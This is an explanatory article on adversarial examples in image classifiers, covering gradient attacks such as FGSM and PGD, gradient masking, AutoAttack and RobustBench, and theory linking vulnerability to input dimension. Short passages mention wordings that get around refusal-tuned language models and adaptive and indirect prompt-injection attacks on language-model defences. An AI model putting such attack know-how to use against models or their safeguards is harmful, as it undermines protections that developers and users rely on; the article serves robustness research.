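# What undefended, standard-trained neural networks reveal about the sources of adversarial vulnerability

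## Adversarial examples and what counts as an undefended model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer on it. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Many of these networks are undefended, meaning that their developers trained them on labelled pictures and checked their accuracy on new ones, but added no protection against adversarial examples. Undefended networks are the natural place to look for the cause of the vulnerability, because a defence changes the network or its input and so changes the thing under study.

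### One image and one perturbation

AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, correctly labels a photograph of a dog. When a certain pattern, too faint for a person to notice, is added to the photograph, AlexNet labels it an ostrich. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces this example and exaggerates the pattern so that readers can see it. The pattern is the adversarial perturbation, which consists of a small positive or negative number added to each pixel value.

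Without a limit on how much an attack may change an image, an attacker could replace the dog with an ostrich. The perturbation budget, written ε, sets that limit, and a norm measures the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attack move every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. The same ℓ∞ change to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives about 12, so a budget means little without the norm and the image size.

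In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can calculate how changing each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may rely on transfer, where a perturbation made for one network also works against another.

Two measurements recur in this research, robust accuracy and the smallest adversarial perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50, a common architecture, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes. It labelled 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.7% after an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack might have found errors that this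 one missed. The smallest adversarial perturbation is the shortest change to a single image that alters the network's label for it. Measuring it requires no budget, but any perturbation that an attack finds may be longer than the true minimum.

### Two gradient attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights, but not the images, to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. If L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on image x with label y, the gradient of L with respect to x shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and at what rate.

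Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The method changes every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it further. The method came from the view that networks behave almost linearly around an image. Though crude, it works well against ordinary networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

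Real losses curve, so a direction that helps at the original image may stop helping partway through the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel value started at 100 and is now 107. The attack runs the current image through the network and computes the loss and its gradient with respect to each pixel value. If the gradient for this pixel value is positive, the value rises by 2 to 109. That is 9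 away from the original, so projection brings it back to 108. The attack updates all the other pixel values in the same way at the same time, and the next step starts from the new image.

The result of a PGD attack can depend on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. It is therefore unlikely that a gradient attack could easily find a much more damaging perturbation on those networks, though an isolated one could still exist. PGD can also fail on a network that has many adversarial examples if the network's gradients are misleading or vanish, a condition called gradient masking.

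### The discovery in ordinary networks

The phenomenon came to light in networks that nobody had tried to defend. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values of x + r between 0 and 1

Finding the smallest perturbation r that makes a deep network assign a chosen wrong label is too hard to do exactly. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" instead uses a standard optimisation routine to minimise a penalty on the size of r plus the loss on the wrong label. This method succeeded on every image and network tested. The paper's ostrich pictures have an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel value.

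The direction of a change to the input matters much more than its size, so random noise does far less harm than adversarial distortions. On MNIST, adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, caused a 43% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half. Random noise of that size caused a 2.7% error rate. At their original, smaller size, the perturbations caused only 5.9%, so transfer was far from complete, but an accident of one training run could hardly explain it. Around the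 same time, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, working from a computer security perspective, used gradient attacks to evade several widely used kinds of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted again in 2017).

### Standard training, adversarial training and defences at inference

Standard training means fitting a network to unmodified or ordinarily augmented data by minimising the average loss:

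minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y)

Nothing in this objective concerns the neighbourhood of a training image. Adversarial training puts an attack inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the procedure runs an attack such as PGD on the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 8. It labelled 86.0% correctly when the perturbations were made on a standard-trained copy of the network, so an attack that defeats an undefended network may barely affect a defended one with the same architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that perturbations made on adversarially trained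 networks transferred better than those made on standard-trained ones.

An inference-time defence acts when the network is in use, without changing its weights. It may filter the input, add randomness or reject suspicious images. *Dithering Defense* (2026), for example, dithers each image before passing it to a pretrained network. Dithering cuts the number of brightness levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. The filter and network together form a defended system, but the network still counts as an undefended model when it runs without the filter.

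### Doubtful cases

An undefended model is a standard-trained network that runs without an inference-time defence. In doubtful cases, a model counts as undefended if its training included no inputs chosen to raise the network's loss and nothing at inference intervenes between the attacker's input and the network's answer. Greater robustness does not by itself make a model defended, because many ordinary design choices shift robustness and a definition that excluded them all would leave almost no models to study.

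*Data augmentation* trains the network on flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of its training images. This counts as standard training because the copies do not depend on the network's mistakes. Even random noise as large as the attack's changes gives much less protection than adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks with each pixel value randomly raised or lowered by ε, the error on FGSM images was 86.2%, against 89.4% without noise and 17.9% after adversarial training. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attack chooses changes whose effects add up. Claims that augmentation improves robustness often refer to augmentation combined with adversarial training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60.07% this way. But the combination does not always help,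 and in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), stronger colour changes lowered robust accuracy.

*Weight decay*, which penalises large weights, is part of standard training, but its strength needs to be reported. Szegedy and colleagues used it in their MNIST networks, so counting it as a defence would exclude models used in the original discovery of adversarial examples. When they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1 in a simple linear classifier, the average smallest adversarial perturbation grew from 0.062 to 0.14, and test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

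*Batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a batch of images, by contrast makes networks more vulnerable. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained standard networks with and without it. On CIFAR-10 it raised the clean accuracy of one small network from 87.9% to 88.7% but cut its accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. Both versions are undefended, but changing how a network runs can change that status. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, traced the harm to the averages that the network stores during training and found that it disappeared when they computed fresh averages from the test batch. A network run this way should not count as the ordinary baseline, because its prediction for each image depends on the other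 images in the batch.

*Large-scale pretraining* changes the amount of data and often the task, but does not train the model on worst-case perturbations. CLIP, a model trained to match over 400 million web images with their captions, remains highly vulnerable at perturbation budgets as small as 1/255, according to Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports robust accuracy near zero for image-similarity scores built on ordinary CLIP and DINO, another large pretrained model. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP model that counts as defended because it was trained adversarially throughout large-scale pretraining. Whether a model is defended depends on its training method, not its scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli,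 Aczel and colleagues (2025) did find that, across 36 models, ten times more training images was associated with attack success about 3 percentage points lower. However, their attacks were visible masks, corruptions and style changes with no norm limit, so the result does not carry over to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations.

*Flatness-seeking optimisers* are the hardest case. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss:

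minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over small changes v of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

The formula has the same shape as adversarial training, with the worst-case change applied to the weights instead of the image. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 37.9% to 56.4% with no loss of clean accuracy. In a text classifier for film reviews it lowered the success of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1%. Crawford and colleagues followed the effect to larger budgets, with a PGD attack that aims at a chosen wrong label:

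| Training of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| SAM | 79.1% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial | not given | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |

A network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) counts as undefended because its training uses no perturbed images. However, it is a poor stand-in for an ordinarily trained network at small perturbation budgets, so it is better to list it separately in studies.

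*Language models tuned to refuse requests* have learned to decline harmful requests as people normally write them. Such a model is undefended against wordings that get around its refusals unless developers searched for those wordings and included them in training, which is a form of adversarial training. This is much as a classifier trained only on unaltered dog images is undefended against the altered dog. A separate filter on prompts or answers makes the whole system defended, even if the model itself is not. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies.

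### What "source of vulnerability" can mean

People who ask where adversarial vulnerability comes from may be asking any of three questions. The first is which property of the images and labels allows or encourages a network to learn a fragile solution. One candidate is the non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the label in natural images but that a small perturbation can reverse. The second is which choice of training objective, optimiser or architecture leads to the fragile solution. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the optimiser, the method for updating weights, from SGD to Adam cut accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 37.9% to 17.4%. The third is in which layer, channel or direction of the finished network a small change to the input grows into a different answer.

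A choice made before training, a part of the network, and a pattern in the images can each be called a source of adversarial vulnerability, and identifying one does not identify the others. Batch normalisation is a choice made before training, and Awais and colleagues point to its stored averages as the part of the network through which it does harm. Neither finding identifies the patterns in the images that an attack exploits.

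Causes also differ in whether they are sufficient or necessary. A cause is sufficient if it produces adversarial examples on its own, and necessary if they cannot occur without it. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient. A cause is not necessary if attacks still succeed after it is removed. Batch normalisation, for example, increases vulnerability but is not necessary for it. When Galloway and colleagues trained a network without it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy still fell from 92.6% on clean images to 27.1% under ℓ∞ PGD.

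The SAM results show a similar pattern. Crawford and colleagues compared each attacked network with four others, trained identically from different random starting weights. Under standard training, 23.1% of the successful perturbations at 1/255 barely changed the combined output of those four, which suggests a weakness peculiar to the attacked network. SAM reduced the share to 0.5%. At 8/255, however, the SAM network was as easy to fool as the standard one, and nearly all the successful perturbations also changed the output of the other four, so removing most of one weakness had left another intact. When several causes are each sufficient to make a network vulnerable, removing one may barely change robust accuracy, and a small change is then weak evidence that the cause was absent.

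## Attacking an undefended model and testing a defended one

Researchers attack defended and undefended models with much the same code but for different reasons. They test a defence to find out whether any perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction. When they study an undefended network, they usually know already that such perturbations exist, and want to find out what they are like and why they work.

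### What a failed attack means

Suppose that PGD at 8/255 leaves a defended CIFAR-10 network with 60% accuracy. Perhaps no perturbation within the budget would fool the network on the images it still classifies correctly, or perhaps PGD missed the ones that would. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defense, so a defender has to show that none exists. A list of failed attacks cannot fully show that, and the tester also needs separate evidence that the attacks were strong.

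There is little such doubt with an undefended network, because an attack at 8/255 nearly always succeeds and the altered image proves it. But almost every standard-trained network fails at that budget, so a successful attack tells researchers little about any particular network. They therefore measure how small a perturbation can be and still fool the network, what structure it has, and how it changes the signals inside the network. For structure, they might test whether the perturbation is concentrated in a few pixels, or whether it also fools networks trained from different random weights.

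### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A simple filter is enough to cause gradient masking. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. A change just large enough to move some pixels to the next level may still fool the network, but PGD won't find it because the gradient is zero.

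Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. A non-differentiable step or numerical instability can make gradients wrong or nonexistent, randomness in the defence can make them erratic, and very deep computations can make them vanish or explode. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on these effects. New attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh partially.

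Those attacks were adaptive, meaning that Athalye and colleagues designed each one with knowledge of the defence it targeted. Against a filter whose output stays close to its input, they passed the image through the real filter but computed the gradient as if the filter did nothing, which gave an inexact but useful gradient. Against a randomised defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients both used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

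Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Any of these five signs means that the gradient attack is working badly. An attack with no limit on the perturbation, for instance, should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one of another class. The absence of all five signs is much weaker evidence that the attack is working well. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although it does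 not cover every case of gradient masking.

Recent guidance still focuses on adaptive attacks and now calls for testing language models with them too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes human and automated attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences of language models, most of which had never faced a strong adaptive attack. But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares adaptive and fixed versions of three attacks on eight defences of Gemini 2.0, a Google language model, and reports that the fixed version did better in eight of the 24 cases. It is therefore safest to run both and count a defence as successful only where both fail.

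### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time to design, and the result depends on who designs them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together AutoAttack so that anyone could run the same demanding test on any classifier without tuning it. An image counts as robustly classified only if four attacks all fail on it:

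- a version of PGD that follows the usual loss and sets its own step size, starting at twice the budget and halving the step whenever progress stalls;
- the same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation;
- Square Attack, a black-box search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. They proposed it as the minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

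RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In April 2026 the best entry for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was adversarially trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack, so a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy found by any known attack. One defence falls from 71.28% to 64.20% in that column, and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly to stop developers from tailoring their defences to AutoAttack.

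Careful studies therefore supplement a standard score with further checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and evidence that each attack has converged. The study also runs AutoAttack at several budgets, which matters even more for undefended networks.

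### The uses of an undefended baseline

Most tests of defences include an undefended network, often just to check that the attack works. If the attack fails on that network, its code or settings are probably at fault, because adversarial examples almost certainly exist. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a 20-step PGD attack quickly raised the loss of a standard-trained network but raised the loss of two adversarially trained ones much more slowly. Because the attack worked on the standard network, the slower rise is unlikely to be due to a broken attack. The standard network's result could not show how the two defended networks compared. Their average losses at a budget of 0.1 ended only 0.052 apart, yet their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by nearly 60 percentage points.

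An undefended network can also serve as the control for an intervention. To learn how batch normalisation affects vulnerability, researchers train one network with it and one without, using the same architecture, data and other settings. They need to create new perturbations for each network, because perturbations made for the baseline may make the altered network look more robust than it is.

Researchers looking for the causes of adversarial vulnerability study the undefended network itself. A standard-trained WideResNet-28-10 is last in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used a network with the same design and scores to estimate how much of the space of possible images it assigns to each class. They repeatedly started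 from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class varied along only about 10. If each class region fills so much of the space, any image is probably close to a region of the wrong class. The starting noise already varies in every direction, so the count partly reflects the sampling method. Even so, meaningless images that the network classifies with high confidence can evidently be reached from a great many starting points, which robust accuracy alone would not show.

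### The floor effect

The standard WideResNet and the ClusTR defence both have a robust accuracy of 0.00% on RobustBench, which means that, for every test image, both networks have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 8/255. ClusTR may still have had an effect, but because of the floor effect, scores that have reached their lowest possible value cannot show it.

Floor effects do the most harm in research on the causes of adversarial vulnerability. Suppose a design change doubles the size of a network's smallest adversarial perturbations from 1/255 to 2/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stays at zero, so the change looks irrelevant. Comparing many networks does not help, because nothing can correlate with a score that is zero for all of them.

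The simplest remedy is a smaller budget. The networks that Crawford and colleagues trained with and without SAM, for example, were about equally easy to fool at 8/255 but clearly different at 1/255. However, a budget that suits one pair of networks may be too large or too small for another, and a curve of accuracy against budget avoids having to choose. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting the whole curve and build it from the smallest perturbations. Let d(x) be the length of the shortest perturbation found for image x, or zero if the network already gets the image wrong. The accuracy at budget ε is then

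ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε

If the smallest perturbations that make a network misclassify four images are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, in units of 1/255, its accuracy starts at 100%, falls by 25 percentage points at each of those values, and reaches zero at 3. The area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size equals the average smallest perturbation, here 1.5. A second network whose smallest perturbations are all twice as large has an average of 3. Both networks score 0% at 8/255, but their curves and averages differ.

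An average across budgets can mislead when two networks' curves cross, because one network may be better at small budgets and the other at large ones. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. As they varied the budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking. The norm also matters, because a network that resists small changes to every pixel may fail under large changes to a few.

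These remedies bring back a problem that undefended networks had seemed to avoid. Many attacks on a standard-trained network fail at 1/255, and each failure could mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack did not find it. If the attack finds existing adversarial examples more reliably on one network than on another, that difference can be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

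Scionis and colleagues reduce that risk by running a pool of seven attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. They then looked for combinations that need less computation but come close to the full pool. On 13 models not used to choose the combinations, the largest combination traced the curve at least as accurately as AutoAttack for 12 models under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The software also matters. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute many unreliable results to unverified attack code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark ranks attack implementations under equal conditions.

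### Gradient masking without a defence

Ordinary training can also leave a network with misleading gradients, because of the way computers round numbers. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score called a logit, written z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability p of the true class y. Both quantities depend only on the logit margin m, which measures how far the true class's logit exceeds those of all the other classes combined:

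m = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

L = log(1 + exp(−m))

In single precision, the most common number format, the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number is about 10⁻⁷. Once exp(−m) falls below roughly half that gap, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), this happens at a margin m of about 16.6. The limit is about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 36.7 in double precision. For example, if a three-class network gives the true class a logit of 9 and the others −9, the margin is 17.3 and the true loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard software running in single precision returns a probability of 1 and a loss of 0.

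The gradient that an attack follows has one term for the true class and one for each of the others:

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇ₓz_j

When p_y rounds to 1, the first term is zero, so the attack no longer pushes down the logit of the true class. The other terms are tiny but nonzero, and PGD can still move the image because it uses only the sign of the gradient. At a margin of about 88, those terms also round to zero, and PGD stops moving the image.

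Training encourages large margins because a larger margin always lowers the loss. When Barron and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, the margins reached 16.6, although the researchers weren't trying to make them large.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the extreme case in image classifiers. They trained ordinary networks to recognise whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. On a ResNet-20, every entry of the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. On a three-layer network, this happened for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the empty ones. For the empty bubbles, the network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹, which single precision can represent. This fits Barron and colleagues' calculation, in which the terms for wrong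 classes vanish much later than the term for the true class. Mahmood and colleagues knew of no earlier case of gradient masking without a defence.

The easy task probably made zero gradients more common, because a network can become almost certain about clearly filled or empty bubbles. When Mahmood and colleagues added ambiguous marks to the training images, the ResNet-20 had a zero gradient at the first step for only 23 of the filled bubbles and 156 of the empty ones.

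The remedy is to change the loss that the attack follows, which leaves the network as it is. Dividing all the logits by the same number changes no decision but can bring the gradient back. Croce and Hein showed this on a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient had been zero in almost every pixel. For AutoAttack they designed a loss that such rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

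DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third-largest logit)

A network with two classes has no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues adapted the formula for the ballot networks and overcame the masking. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept cross-entropy but first rescaled the logits, using the gap between the top two to choose the scale that minimises rounding error. Their attack was stronger than those using plain cross-entropy or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

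Studies that compare undefended networks need the same precaution. Longer training tends to widen logit margins, so a network could appear to gain robustness during training when its gradients had only become less accurate. Repeating the attack with rescaled logits or in double precision takes little compute and can show whether this has happened.

### Ordinary properties used as defences

Fort found that perturbations that fool a network's output often fail to fool its intermediate layers, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on that finding in 2024. Their method, "Ensemble everything everywhere", makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers, and combines them using a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. Although the method does not require adversarial training, the noise and the combining rule make the system a defended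 one.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench in April 2026 reached about 42.7%. The defence had also held up against AutoAttack, and attacks with no limit on the perturbation produced patterns that looked like the target class, as they often do on robust networks. Both observations seemed to support the claim.

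Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, showed that the robustness came almost entirely from gradient masking. The largest models behind the original claim were not public, so the researchers trained their own with the official code. On 100 test images, AutoAttack left these models with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. An adaptive attack that accounted for the randomness and the combining rule reduced those figures to 3.5% and 0.3%. It used only techniques that other researchers had already published.

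Zhang and colleagues altered the defended model so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation on the altered model. The evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim. An undefended baseline would not have exposed the problem, because AutoAttack works well on ordinary networks.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, used a similar property of a standard ResNet-18. For each layer, they averaged the network's internal signals over all the training images of a class to get a "class centre". If a test image did not resemble any centre closely enough, they treated it as adversarial and chose its label by a vote among three middle layers, based on the nearest centre. All other images kept the network's own label. On CIFAR-10,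 this raised accuracy under attack from 4.9% to 46.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.24% to 80.01%. They concluded that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that their final layers hide.

However, the attack ran for 20 steps at 8/255 and raised only the loss at the network's final output. It did not target the new read-out's class centres, detector or vote, and Sun and colleagues report no adaptive attack. They also used a ResNet-20 to choose the three layers for their accuracy on adversarial examples from this same kind of attack, then kept those layers for the ResNet-18. The attack may have been weak even against the plain network, since it left 4.9% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the standard model on RobustBench to zero.

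The 46.1% is good evidence that information about the true class survives in the middle layers when an attack targets the output. It is only an upper bound on how well the combined system would resist an attacker who knew about the read-out, and the collapse of "Ensemble everything everywhere" suggests that the true figure could be far lower.

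## Theory of gradient size and input dimension, and its tests

One early explanation of adversarial vulnerability is that an image has so many pixel values that tiny changes to all of them add up. Several mathematical results have since tied vulnerability to d, the number of values in the input, often with a factor of √d. The results differ in how they explain this factor, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

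### The linear argument in numbers

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ shifts the output w · x by w · δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, the largest shift comes from giving every entry the sign of its weight:

w · δ = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

If a linear unit has d inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε can shift its output by up to εmd, so the possible shift grows with the number of pixels even if m and ε stay fixed. An 8-bit camera discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, and a sensible classifier would ignore changes that small. But a linear unit with enough inputs responds strongly to them when they all shift the output in the same direction.

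The shift grows in proportion to d only if the size of the weights stays constant as the input grows. In practice, developers use smaller weights for larger inputs. If the weight vector has length 1 and equal-sized entries, each weight has size 1/√d and the largest shift is ε√d. With ε = 8/255, that is about 1.7 for a 32-by-32 colour image (d = 3,072) and about 12 for a 224-by-224 one (d = 150,528). If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03 at both sizes.

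Chosen signs therefore have √d times the effect of random ones, or 55 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) proved that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations, by a factor proportional to √d. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' networks still classified many digits correctly under heavy random noise but none under much smaller adversarial distortions.

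Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by running the fast gradient sign method on logistic regression, a linear classifier. Its error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. Deep networks are nonlinear, but many of their parts are nearly linear. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive signals on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack on deep networks as evidence for the linear explanation. They also reported that radial basis function networks, which are much less linear, were significantly less vulnerable.

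However, a large shift in a unit's output doesn't necessarily change the label. For example, a unit whose weights all equal 1/√d outputs the image's average brightness times √d. On a 32-by-32 color image, the attack at 8/255 shifts this output by 1.7, but raising the average brightness from 0.3 to 0.7 shifts it by 22. Both shifts grow in proportion to √d, so a classifier that used this unit to separate dark pictures from bright ones would be hard to fool at any image size. Vulnerability increases with dimension only if the attack's effect grows faster than the natural difference between the classes, and the linear argument doesn't show that it does.

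### From weights to gradients

In a nonlinear network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out the relation. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ∇ₓL · δ

and the largest value of the right-hand side within the budget is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ∇ₓL · δ = ε‖∇ₓL‖*

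The star marks the dual norm, which is the largest value that ∇ₓL · δ can reach when δ has size 1. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the Euclidean length. For example, if an image has two pixel values and the gradient is (3, −4), an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 uses δ = (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by 0.7. An ℓ2 attack of the same size uses δ = (0.06, −0.08) and raises it by 0.5.

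Comparing robustness across image sizes also requires a comparable perturbation budget at each size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the change per pixel constant, so the ℓ2 budget grows as √d while the ℓ∞ budget, ε∞, stays the same. If a typical gradient entry has size g, the loss rises by about ε∞ · d · g under either norm. A network can therefore keep its robustness on larger images only if g shrinks at least as fast as 1/d.

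The usual way of initializing a network's weights doesn't achieve this. Developers draw the weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals stay roughly the same size as they pass through the layers. In a single linear unit with d inputs, a typical weight then has a magnitude of about 1/√d, and the attack's effect is ε∞ · d · (1/√d) = ε∞√d.

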